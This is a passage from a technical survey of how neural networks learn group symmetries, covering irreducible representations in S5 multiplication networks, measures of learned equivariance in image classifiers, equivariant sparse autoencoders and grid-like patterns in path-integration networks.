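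The preference for the standard irrep is surprising because sign-standard separates the answers better. Sign-standard alone gives the correct answer a lead of 3, which the standard irrep gives only when combined with the sign irrep. Chughtai and colleagues also note that sign-standard performs better for the same total size of weights.

### Counting neurons

Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons an irrep requires depends on the size of its smallest rho-set, a set of vectors that the irrep's matrices rearrange. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, so the standard irrep, whose smallest rho-set has five vectors, needs 25 neurons. The sign-standard irrep's matrices also reverse vectors, so its smallest rho-set contains those five vectors and their negatives, and its circuit needs 100 neurons.

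| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest rho-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | Frequency in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2, plus an output bias | High |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | High |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | Lower |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 | Lower |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 | Lower |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

(Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep, but 10 are enough. S5 rearranges the ten pairs of objects, and projecting the ten corresponding unit vectors onto this irrep gives a rho-set.)

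Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by rho-set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. Rho-set size therefore explains the preference for the standard irrep and the appearance of five-dimensional ones, the two results that predictions based on dimension got wrong. It also explains why the six-dimensional irrep never appeared, since its complete circuit needs 400 neurons and the networks had 128.

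The match is weaker for the three irreps in the middle of the table. A circuit of 36 neurons should be much easier to learn than one of 100, but Chughtai and colleagues describe the frequencies of these irreps as approximately equal. The explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and the evidence for it covers six irreps of one group.

The neuron count cannot be a strict limit either. One of Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks had four key irreps. Complete circuits for even the four irreps that need the fewest neurons would take 2 + 25 + 36 + 100 = 163 neurons, more than the network had, so at least one of its circuits must have been incomplete.

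Training doesn't directly penalize the number of neurons a circuit uses, so the explanation also needs a reason why training would favor small circuits. One possibility is that small circuits are more likely to be completed by chance. Suppose 119 neurons, the number of standard neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' main network, each settled on a random pair of vectors. On average, 0.2 of the 25 pairs for the standard irrep would have no neuron, compared with 1.3 of the 36 pairs for the six-vector set and 30 of the 100 pairs for a ten-vector set. Nobody has shown that neurons settle on pairs at random, but random pairing would fit Wu and colleagues' observation that missing pairs are more common in groups with larger rho-sets.

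### Why a neuron settles on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes the training process rather than the finished circuit. Its theorem covers networks in which each neuron computes (L(x) + R(y))² and multiplies the result by an output weight U(z) for each candidate z. The network trains on the full multiplication table in infinitely small steps. The overall size of each neuron's L, R and U stays fixed, so training can change only their directions.

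The last assumption is that the logits are very small, so the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising the correct logits relative to the average logit. Each neuron contributes separately to this difference, so the neurons train independently. Each one maximises its own "energy", which is essentially the average of L(x)R(y)U(xy) over all input pairs.

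The group Fourier transform splits this energy into one term for each non-trivial irrep, and each term is a product of three factors, from L, R and U. The product form favours concentrating a neuron's weights in one irrep. A neuron that does so scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it instead divides its squared size equally between two irreps of the same dimension, each factor falls to about 0.71, so each term is about 0.35 and the total is about 0.71. The even split is an unstable balance point because each factor grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so an irrep with a slight lead pulls further ahead.

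The same thing happens within an irrep. In a four-dimensional irrep, a neuron's coefficients form a 4-by-4 matrix, which can act along up to four independent directions. Spreading the weight over several directions lowers the energy, as spreading it over several irreps does, so the matrix ends up acting along only one direction and has rank one.

The proof classifies all the points where training could stop. Training can reach some of them only from starting weights that have probability zero. The rest are either the concentrated solutions or saddle points, where some direction still increases the objective. Training from a random start almost surely avoids the saddle points, so with probability one each neuron ends up with a single irrep (or a pair of complex conjugates) and rank-one coefficients.

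The coefficient matrices A, B and C for the weights L, R and U are also related, with C a positive multiple of BA. In modular addition, the coefficients are single complex numbers, so the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

An experiment on a non-commutative group of 21 elements agreed with the theorem. Each of the 20 neurons examined used one conjugate pair of irreps, and the coefficients became aligned and close to rank one. The network also reached 100 per cent accuracy, which the theorem does not guarantee for non-commutative groups.

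The proof uses the small-logit approximation for unlimited training time, but this approximation is only guaranteed to stay close to real training for a limited time. The theorem is stated for every finite group, but the rank-one part cannot hold for the quaternionic irreps of the dicyclic group, because the coefficients of a neuron with real weights always have full rank there.

### From single neurons to rho-sets

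For S5, the theorem's neurons have the same form as those in the rho-set circuit, where the matrices are A = abᵀ for the left input, B = −b′aᵀ for the right input and C = −b′bᵀ for the output. Multiplying gives BA = −b′(aᵀa)bᵀ, a positive multiple of C, as the theorem requires. Wu and colleagues had already measured this relation in trained ReLU networks, after guessing it by analogy with modular addition. The agreement suggests that this part of the result does not depend on squaring.

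The theorem also explains why the two inputs of a neuron share the vector a. If their vectors differed, the neuron could raise its energy by making them the same.

The theorem does not explain why different neurons share the same a, or why their other vectors come from a small set. Rotating a, b or b′ within the irrep leaves the energy unchanged, and the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The vectors should therefore end up pointing in all directions equally often. Neurons with such vectors can multiply matrices together, but a typical one would not be constant on the cosets of any subgroup, whereas the neurons in trained S5 networks are. The coset structure must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the ReLU, the penalty on large weights or interactions between neurons later in training.

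*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies the end of training by looking for the weights that, for their size, give the correct answer the largest margin. Networks trained with a very small penalty on large weights approach this maximum margin. Wu and colleagues report that, for squaring networks, the maximum-margin solution has the irrep structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed and has the same margin on every input.

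Wu and colleagues use this to suggest that neurons share the vector a because sharing it is one way to give the network the same margin everywhere. They call the argument heuristic, and it does not fit their networks that lacked a shared vector.

### Which irrep wins

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports that in networks trained on S4, neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often, although the energy argument appears to favour small ones. The highest energy a neuron can reach is inversely proportional to the square root of its irrep's dimension, so a neuron with a four-dimensional irrep can reach only half the energy of one with the sign irrep. The paper attributes the result to the starting weights. A larger share of a random function lies in a higher-dimensional irrep, and training amplifies this initial advantage.

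In S5, this effect would favour the wrong irreps. The six-dimensional irrep starts with 30 per cent of the variation on average, yet it never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks. The sign irrep, which starts with 0.8 per cent, was among the most common. One measure is a count of neurons and the other a count of networks, but an irrep that most neurons favoured should still appear in at least one network.

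The simplified model also cannot explain why networks learn the standard irrep more often than sign-standard. It distinguishes irreps only by their dimension and by whether they are real, complex or quaternionic. The standard and sign-standard irreps are both real and four-dimensional, so the model predicts that each neuron is equally likely to learn either. If networks favour the standard irrep because its rho-set is smaller, replacing the ReLU with squaring should weaken that preference. Training otherwise identical S5 networks with the two activation functions would test this.

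The theory is more complete for commutative groups with an odd number of elements, assuming both inputs share one embedding. In this case, a neuron is equally likely to learn any non-trivial irrep. If the phases are aligned at the start, the irrep with the largest initial size always becomes dominant, and its lead grows exponentially. One could then predict the dominant irrep from the starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that starting weights might contain "lottery tickets" that would let researchers anticipate the learned features before training.

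But predicting which irrep each neuron will learn is not enough to predict which ones the whole network will keep. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 had 512 neurons and used only five of the 56 available frequencies. If each neuron had learned a frequency independently, with every frequency equally likely, the chance of even one going unused would have been about 0.5 per cent. Something must have biased the neurons towards the same frequencies or removed the others later.

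The penalty on large weights is a plausible cause, as a rough calculation shows. Compare a network that uses Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies equally with one that uses all 56:

| How the cost of a frequency grows | Lead with 5 frequencies | Lead with 56 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its contribution to the logits | 0.96 | 2.02 |
| With the squared size of its weights | 0.43 | 0.27 |

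Each row holds the total penalty fixed. Under the first rule, using every frequency is best because all the wrong answers then score equally badly. Under the second, the five frequencies do better because a squaring neuron's contribution grows with the cube of the overall size of its weights, while its penalty grows only with the square. A few strong frequencies therefore contribute more than many weak ones for the same penalty. The calculation assumes that every frequency uses the same number of neurons, and it applies to squaring neurons rather than the ReLU network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Still, it shows that which features give the largest margin for a given size depends on how one measures size.

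### The order of learning

Irreps can also appear at different times in training. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs, the sign irrep consistently appeared first. It is easy to learn, although it cannot solve the task alone. The other irreps did not appear strictly in order of dimension.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues study the order in which networks learn features in *Sequential Group Composition*, where the task is to multiply a whole sequence of group elements. They treat learning as a series of steps that alternate between selecting a feature and strengthening it.

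Their inputs encode each group element by applying it to one fixed vector, rather than by giving it an arbitrary label. This vector can contain more of one irrep than another, so the choice of encoding can give some irreps a stronger signal before training begins. The S5 networks' labels contain every irrep at equal strength relative to its dimension, so this kind of imbalance cannot explain why the sign irrep came first.

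### Would these accounts predict harder groups?

Stefanou found that networks learned the dihedral group of order 104 more easily than the dicyclic group with the same characters. No published work applies rho-set size or the energy argument to this pair, so the following predictions are inferences.

The size of a rho-set is the size of the group divided by the number of elements that leave one of its vectors in place. In the dihedral group, only the identity and one reflection leave a given corner of the 52-sided polygon in place, so the set of corners has 104/2 = 52 vectors. In the dicyclic group, every subgroup with an even number of elements contains the half-turn, which reverses every vector in the quaternionic irreps, so no such subgroup can leave one of these vectors in place. For 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity leaves a vector in place, so the smallest rho-set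 for each has 104 vectors.

The remaining quaternionic irrep has a set of eight vectors, while its dihedral counterpart has a set of four. The dicyclic set is twice as large in every case, so a complete circuit needs four times as many neurons. The other two-dimensional irreps have the same matrices in both groups and therefore the same rho-sets.

Rho-set size therefore predicts that the dicyclic group is harder, as Stefanou found. A complete circuit would need an unrealistic number of neurons, 2,704 for the 52 corners and 10,816 for the 104 vectors, so a small network would have to approximate it with a sample of the pairs. The larger set might still be harder to approximate because its vectors lie on two circles instead of one.

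The energy argument gives the same prediction for a different reason. A neuron in a two-dimensional real irrep can put all its weight in one direction. In a two-dimensional quaternionic irrep, it has to divide the weight equally between two directions, which lowers the highest possible energy by a factor of 0.71.

This agreement is only modest evidence for either account, since the result was already known and each account predicts only its direction. Dihedral networks would be a better test. Their 25 two-dimensional irreps are all real, so the energy argument predicts no difference between odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. Rho-set size predicts that most odd-numbered irreps are harder, because their smallest sets have 52 vectors, while the smallest sets for even-numbered irreps have at most 26.

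The same comparison would help explain why Stefanou's dicyclic networks learn quaternionic irreps slowly. Those irreps are all odd-numbered, so part of the delay might also appear in dihedral networks, which have no quaternionic irreps.

### Data that fit two groups

Two accurate S5 networks can use different irreps to compute the same answers. In other cases, training can lead to solutions that give different answers. To study one such case, researchers trained networks only on input pairs for which two groups give the same product, then tested which group's multiplication table the networks followed on the remaining pairs.

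For example, every odd permutation in S5 is an even permutation combined with one fixed swap. Moving the swap past an even permutation can change that permutation. If it never did, the result would be a different group of 120 elements, called A5 × C2. The two groups' multiplication tables agree whenever the first element is even and in a tenth of the other cases, or 55 per cent of all pairs.

| Groups | Pairs in common | Result |
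|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5 × C2 | 55% | About 4 of 100 networks learned S5, 6 learned A5 × C2 and 90 learned neither |
| S4 and A4 × C2 | 58% | Of 10,000 networks, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4 × C2 and 93% learned neither |
| C48 × C2 and a non-commutative relative | 75% | Networks learned only the commutative group |
| C100 and C50 × C2 | 51% | Networks learned neither group |

Outside the pairs shared by S5 and A5 × C2, the networks most often followed a rule that matched neither group. Difficulty learning the shared pairs doesn't explain this, because networks trained on 60 per cent of them always generalised to the rest. A list of possible symmetries would not have predicted this result, because it includes only the groups that fit the data.

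The researchers had hoped that networks would prefer the group with the smaller total complexity, defined as the sum of its irreps' dimensions, each raised to some power above 2. With a power of 2.5, this sum appears in the maximum margin formula in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. It did not predict the results well, and the S4 experiment is a clear counterexample. S4 has irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while A4 × C2 has six of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. The sum is smaller for A4 × C2 at any power above 2, but networks learned S4 thirteen times as often.

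Rho-set size does not explain this preference either. A complete circuit for S4 can use 16 neurons, and one for A4 × C2 needs only 18. The counts for S5 and A5 × C2 are 25 and 27. This small difference fits the roughly even split between S5 and A5 × C2, but ten successful networks are too few to draw a conclusion.

Measurements of the trained networks were somewhat more informative. Those that learned S4 tended to have lower training loss, smaller weights and a lower local learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means that more changes to a network's weights leave the loss almost the same. But many networks that learned neither group also had low training loss and a low coefficient. The coefficient and the loss were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate their effects. These measurements also came from the end of training, so they did not predict the outcome in advance.

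To find out when training determines which group a network learns, the researchers made small random changes to the weights at different points in training, then let training continue. At the start, such changes could alter the outcome, but it became robust to them well before the test answers showed which group the network had learned. This is evidence against a simple lottery in which the starting weights firmly determine the group. Even after networks had fully learned S5, further training on only the shared pairs made 7 per cent of them partly lose it, although they still answered all the shared pairs correctly.

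### An open problem

Levine argues that these small circuits are relevant to AI safety because training selects one of several algorithms that can fit the same data. Networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so predicting that behaviour requires knowing which algorithm each network learned.

Levine's open problem is the simplest version of this question, in which the group is known and only the irreps vary. The setup is a fixed finite group and a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights, trained in infinitely small steps with a penalty on large weights. The task is to find the probability that each possible set of irreps appears in the trained network's outputs, given the network's width and the strength of the penalty.

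As of early December 2026, no solution appears to have been published. The existing theorem gives the probabilities for a single neuron in certain commutative groups, without a penalty on large weights, and leaves the distribution for general groups open. Treating a network as a collection of independent neurons would not be enough, because Nanda and colleagues' network used far fewer frequencies than independent choices would produce.

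Levine proposes that a theorem would have to explain Chughtai and colleagues' results. For S5, it would have to explain why the sign and standard irreps often appeared together, why sign-standard appeared less often, and why the six-dimensional irrep appeared in none of the 50 networks.

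## Image networks: symmetries that hold only approximately

Multiplication in S5 obeys its symmetries exactly, and researchers can test a network on all 14,400 inputs. With photographs, the symmetries are only approximate, and researchers can't test every possible input. An image is a grid of pixels, and only whole-pixel shifts, quarter turns and some reflections map the grid onto itself. To rotate an image by 30 degrees or shift it by half a pixel, software has to estimate new pixel values by blending old ones. Shifts and rotations also push part of the picture out of the frame. The correct answer may change too, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. And people usually photograph things the right way up, so a network's training data contains few upside-down objects.

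A trained image network can follow a symmetry only to some degree, so researchers need to measure how closely it does. They also need a baseline, because a score of 0.9 means little if an untrained network would score 0.9 too.

### Fitting a map and testing it on new images

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed a direct test:

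1. Choose a layer and a transformation g, such as a quarter turn. Write φ(x) for the layer's activations on the image x.
2. Using one set of images, find a matrix M and a vector b for which Mφ(x) + b is close to φ(gx).
3. Check the prediction on images that played no part in the fitting.

The test is informative because the map from φ(x) to φ(gx) must be linear and the same for every image. Without these restrictions, some map exists whenever the layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, because one could reconstruct it, rotate it and run the network again. The map also needs few free parameters to avoid overfitting. In a trial on hand-designed image features, an unrestricted matrix with about a million entries overfitted badly on 1,000 training images. For convolutional networks, Lenc and Vedaldi therefore used a map that moves each activation to its new position and then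 applies a small filter. This filter can move activity between channels, where each channel holds the output of one of the network's filters at every position.

They tried this on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. They transformed each image, used a fitted map to undo the effect at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. AlexNet misclassified 43% of ordinary images.

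| Layer corrected | Left-right mirror | Upside-down flip | Shrinking by 29% | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 45 | 44 |
| 2 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| 4 | 44 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 44 | 51 | 50 | 53 |

The correction recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to a vertical flip or a quarter turn at the first layer, and about 70 per cent of the loss from a quarter turn at the fifth. Left-right mirroring needs no correction because AlexNet already treats mirror images alike. Lenc and Vedaldi say the same of shrinking, but in their own figures correction improves accuracy on shrunken images.

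In the fifth layer, 99.6 per cent of channels were approximately invariant to mirroring, compared with 18 per cent for upside-down flips and 22 per cent for quarter turns. The difference fits the data, since a mirrored street scene still looks like a plausible photograph.

For the table, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the maps to produce correct classifications. When they fitted maps to match the activations instead, the maps for the third layer onwards gave a closer match but worse classifications. A small error in the activations can therefore still lead later layers to a wrong classification.

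### Rotated families of neurons

A fitted map describes a whole layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined individual neurons in InceptionV1, another convolutional classifier, and found that many are transformed copies of one another. Ten of its neurons detect curves, each at a different orientation. Rotating a curve moves the activity from one of these neurons to the next, as with the twelve neurons spaced around a clock face. Line detectors form a similar family, but it repeats after half a turn because a line looks the same after half a turn.

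Other families involve colour. Some neurons respond to one hue on one side of an edge and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating this pattern by 180 degrees swaps the two hues, and so does moving each hue halfway around the colour wheel, so both changes lead to the same neuron. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

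The weights between these neurons repeat as well. If T(a) is the rotated counterpart of neuron a, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The connection between two curve detectors therefore depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations. If ten early detectors feed ten later ones, the symmetry reduces 100 connections to ten patterns. (Each connection is a small filter, which rotates along with the neurons.)

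Researchers can use this repetition to check a proposed circuit. Suppose someone studies one late curve detector and concludes that early detectors for the same orientation excite it, while those for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The symmetry then predicts the weights of every other detector in the family. If the pattern were an accident of one neuron's weights, it would be unlikely to recur, correctly rotated, in the others. Olah and colleagues show the predicted pattern in four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart.

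The check can't catch a mistake that applies equally to the whole family, such as misreading what all the early neurons detect. Olah and colleagues also picked clean examples, and acknowledge that some families have missing members and that copies may be inexact. They don't report how often the check fails.

They did make one prediction about a new network. They trained a model in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design, and found counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. Because the design guaranteed the copies, only the kinds of features that appeared count as evidence. That evidence is fairly weak, because they compared the features by eye and the model classified images very badly.

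Shahverdi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such families. They prove that a symmetric network with identifiable weights is symmetric at every layer, and their theorem also covers convolutional networks in which rotating the image corresponds to rotating the filters. But the theorem assumes exact symmetry, and identifiability is still an open problem for ReLU networks such as InceptionV1.

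### The Lie derivative and aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured violations of symmetry without fitting a map. They transform the input by a tiny amount t, run the network f, undo the transformation at the output, and calculate how fast the result changes with t. In symbols, the Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x)] at t = 0,

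where ρ₁(t) transforms the input and ρ₂(t) is the matching transformation of the output. For a classifier, ρ₂ does nothing, so the Lie derivative is the speed at which the class scores change as the image slides or turns. The local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x), averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. If Lf is zero for every input and every basic direction of movement, the network is exactly equivariant to all the transformations that small steps can build up. That includes rotations but not reflections.

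The derivative of a whole network is a sum of contributions from its layers. Each contribution is the layer's own violation of the symmetry, amplified or shrunk by the later layers, so one can compare the contributions to find where the violations arise.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had lower translation error. Convolutional networks have shift equivariance built into their filters, but at equal accuracy their error was no lower than that of vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate them through attention. A larger model, more data or a better training method reduced the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. Better training could improve both equivariance and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that equivariance causes accuracy.

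Built-in shift equivariance helps so little largely because of aliasing, in which a grid too coarse to capture a fine pattern records it as a coarser one. Suppose twelve sensors are evenly spaced around a circle. A wave with eight peaks and a wave with four peaks give the same twelve readings. The readings still match if both waves move by the full gap between two sensors, but if both move by half the gap, each wave's readings are the negatives of the other's.

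A ReLU breaks shift symmetry because it adds an eight-peak component to a four-peak wave. When the input shifts by half the gap between grid points, the two components combine differently, so the layer's output is no longer a shifted copy of the original output. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss this effect. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from activation functions and layers that shrink the grid. In the transformers, the largest single source was the step that cuts the image into patches.

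Learned symmetry was also weaker on unfamiliar images. The symmetry error was higher on test images than on training images, and highest on medical images. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

### Newer measures and their blind spots

Calculating a Lie derivative for a hidden layer requires specifying how its activations should transform. Gruver and colleagues assumed that the activations move in the same way as the image. This is incomplete for a layer of curve detectors, because rotating the image also moves activity to other channels.

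*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) avoids the assumption by using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two similarity matrices, like those in representational similarity analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. One matrix is for the original images and the other is for their rotated copies. If rotating the images rotates or reflects the activation vectors, the matrices are the same and CKA is 1.

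The measures were compared on networks that process sets of points in the plane, using a Lie derivative scaled by the size of the features. Lower values should mean better equivariance.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation symmetry built in | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

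The Lie derivative ranks the exactly equivariant network last because it assumes the wrong transformation for the features. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features barely respond to any input. These rankings cast doubt on some layer-by-layer uses of the measure, but much less on the comparison of 410 classifiers, whose class scores should stay the same under small shifts.

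A CKA score below 1 rules out exact equivariance if the features should rotate or reflect, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it. CKA also barely responds to aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues discarded points to shrink the output grid of a network with built-in symmetry, the true error rose from 13.4 to 21.7 per cent. Blurring first reduced it to 15.3 per cent. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout.

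The researchers also tried mutual information, which measures how much the activations for an image reveal about those for its rotated copy. With every possible 4-by-4 black-and-white image as input, this measure correctly detected that an edge filter is equivariant to half turns, even though a half turn flips the sign of the filter's output. But at full detail, unprocessed images scored perfectly even when they shuffled the pairs, because every image was unique.

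In two studies from 2026, training on transformed copies of images usually strengthened learned equivariance. Schlesinger and colleagues found this on most of their six types of task, but not when networks added colour to images. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai scored equivariance (whether a linear map connects the activations for the original and transformed images) separately from invariance (whether that map is close to the identity). In the deep layers of an 18-layer convolutional network, training on transformed copies raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41. These scores may be too low, because Schlesinger and colleagues showed that the method counts information as lost when a rotation moves it between channels.

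*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) investigates the mechanism in transformers trained on shifted three-dimensional shapes. The first attention layer subtracts features that move with the object, and the attention pattern in the next block then barely depends on the object's position.

The closest counterpart to key irreps comes from colour. Hues form a circle, so the group Fourier transform splits a network's response to changing hue into frequencies. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) found that the first two frequencies accounted for 84 to 88 per cent of the variation in trained vision networks. This concentration isn't evidence of learning, because under one protocol the figure was 97.6 per cent for an untrained network and 86.8 per cent for a trained one. It would be evidence in S5, where the weights start at chance levels. Unlike the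 labels in S5, pixel colours already vary smoothly with hue, and any smooth response consists mostly of low frequencies.

Sun also found that a random rotation of the activations could score better on a geometric measure than a correctly fitted rotation, even though the random one ruined the network's later computation. A geometric score therefore can't replace an intervention.

### Sparse autoencoders on symmetric data

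Rotated families are easy to see when each neuron detects one thing, but networks often spread a concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate such concepts. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, all but a few of which are zero. Its decoder assigns a fixed vector to each latent and adds up the vectors of the active latents to rebuild the original activations. Researchers train the autoencoder to make this reconstruction accurate and hope that each latent will match one concept.

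In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) argue that symmetries in the data make it harder for a sparse autoencoder to learn one latent per concept. Suppose a network's activations for a square depend on which of four orientations the image is in. An autoencoder with only one latent per concept has too few to represent every orientation separately. It can still reconstruct the activations well by learning latents that are useful for many unrelated images but match no single concept. With four times as many latents, it could learn one for each orientation, but nothing would identify the four as versions of the same concept.

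Their equivariant version has two parts, which they train separately:

- An autoencoder learns to give an image the same latents however it is turned, and to reconstruct the activations for one reference orientation.
- A matrix M learns to predict the effect of turning the image, so that Mᵖ times the reference activations approximates the activations after p quarter turns.

Like Lenc and Vedaldi's map, M takes the activations for an image to the activations for a transformed copy, in this case one rotated by a quarter turn. Four quarter turns return the image to its original orientation, so M⁴ should act as the identity on the activations, and the powers of M would then form a representation of C₄. A second matrix plays the same role for flips.

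The next table shows how much variance M explains in the activations of the turned images, compared with assuming that turning has no effect. The last column is the share of the remaining variance that M explains.

| Network | No effect assumed | With M | Share of remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, simple shapes | 17.6% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 95.0% | 98.1% | 62% |
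| Galaxy classifier | 90.8% | 94.2% | 37% |
| Blood-cell transformer | 77.7% | 88.3% | 48% |

A fixed matrix describes the effect of quarter turns almost perfectly in the small network. In the two networks for scientific images, it misses about half of that effect or more, even though the overall percentages look high.

Erdogan and Lucic tested whether the latents were useful by training probes on them to answer questions about images of simple shapes. The table below gives F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect probe. The scores are for quarter turns, averaged over three networks, with probes that used either the single most informative latent or the best 16. Each entry is for the best version of its type.

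| Question | Standard, 1 latent | Equivariant, 1 latent | Standard, 16 latents | Equivariant, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| In a given orientation? | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| In a given position? | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| In both? | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The equivariant version does better throughout this table, but its large gain on orientation may be partly an artefact. The formula that reconstructs a rotated image's activations takes the number of quarter turns as an input. If the probes used activations reconstructed this way, they received that information directly, whereas a standard autoencoder has to encode it. The question about presence is a fairer comparison, and the gain there with 16 latents is only 0.04. When flips were included, a wide standard autoencoder scored 0.64 on position, compared with at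 most 0.60 for the equivariant version.

The equivariant autoencoders reconstructed activations better than standard ones of the same width in the small networks, but generally worse in the vision transformer and on the galaxy and blood-cell images. Probes using only their latents were still more accurate on both kinds of scientific image, where the labels don't depend on orientation. Of three ways to train the equivariant version on galaxies, the one that reconstructed activations best gave the least accurate probes. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the latents match real features. Even the best galaxy probes only matched a probe on the network's own activations, and Erdogan and Lucic note that such direct probes often do better.

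## Position-tracking networks: a disputed prediction of hexagonal patterns

Shifts are an exact symmetry of movement in open space, though only an approximate one of photographs. If you start one metre further east and take the same steps, you end up one metre further east. Researchers have used this symmetry to explain a hexagonal pattern in the brain, but they disagree about how much of the pattern it explains.

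### The task and its waves

In the usual version of the task, a simulated animal wanders around a square box 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one step at a time and carries its activations forward, receives the animal's starting position and then its velocity at each step. The network has to use these to report where the animal is, which neuroscientists call path integration.

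Movements in the plane form a group, and two movements combine by adding their displacements. The order does not matter, so the complex irreps are one-dimensional, as they are for a clock. The bounded ones are the plane waves e^(ik·x), where x is the position and the wave vector k sets the wave's direction and frequency. Moving by d multiplies a wave by e^(ik·d), so a network that stores the wave's cosine and sine can update them with a rotation that depends only on the movement.

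However, the symmetry doesn't force a network to use waves. The group of movements is infinite, and some of its representations do not split into irreducible representations. A network could store the animal's two coordinates and add each displacement to them, which respects the symmetry exactly without using periodic functions.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews theories in which each movement d has a fixed matrix W(d) that must update the activations g(x): g(x + d) = W(d)g(x). If the activations must also stay within fixed limits however far the animal goes, they can only be sums of plane waves, and N neurons can represent at most N/2 waves with different frequencies or directions.

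### Three waves make a hexagonal pattern

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that mammals use for navigation. Each fires when the animal is at any point of a triangular lattice, so each firing point has six nearest neighbours, arranged in a hexagon. An animal has several modules of grid cells, with different lattice spacings. Within a module, the cells' lattices have nearly the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Place cells, in the nearby hippocampus, instead fire at one or a few seemingly random places.

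Plane waves can produce this lattice, but they can produce others too. A single wave gives stripes, and two equal waves at right angles give a square lattice. For a hexagonal pattern, add three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart:

h(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x),

where the wave vectors have equal lengths and k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0. At x = 0 the three crests coincide and h = 3. They coincide again at every point of a triangular lattice, with a spacing of about 1.15 wavelengths. Translation symmetry allows all these patterns at any spacing, so something else has to select the hexagons.

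### Hexagons in trained networks

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) describes a recurrent network trained to report position through simulated place cells. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm before training. Of the 512 units in the layer before the output, 129 had significantly hexagonal responses, and the proportion was similar in 100 retrained networks. The hexagons appeared only with regularisation such as dropout, which silenced half of the layer's units at random at each step. Banino and colleagues nevertheless concluded that grid-like responses "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

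Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, later compared those units with smoothed random noise and found that their grid scores, which measure six-fold symmetry, were no higher. The network also failed outside the box it was trained in, where its activations usually stayed at the values they had at the wall, so it had not learned translation symmetry in general.

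Sorscher and colleagues could produce much more regular hexagons, and they had a theory of why. They first set it out in 2019, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. It considers a layer of hidden units that must reproduce the place cells' activity through a weighted sum, and it has three steps:

1. **Waves.** The simulated place cells all have the same response shape and cover the box evenly. The similarity between the outputs at two positions therefore depends only on the displacement between them. The hidden responses that best reproduce such outputs are approximately plane waves.
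2. **A ring of equally good waves.** The place cells' responses are round, so a wave's usefulness depends on its frequency but not its direction. Suppose each place cell has a centre-surround response, with excitation at its preferred position and inhibition in a ring around it. The most useful frequency is then above zero, and waves of that frequency in all directions are equally useful.
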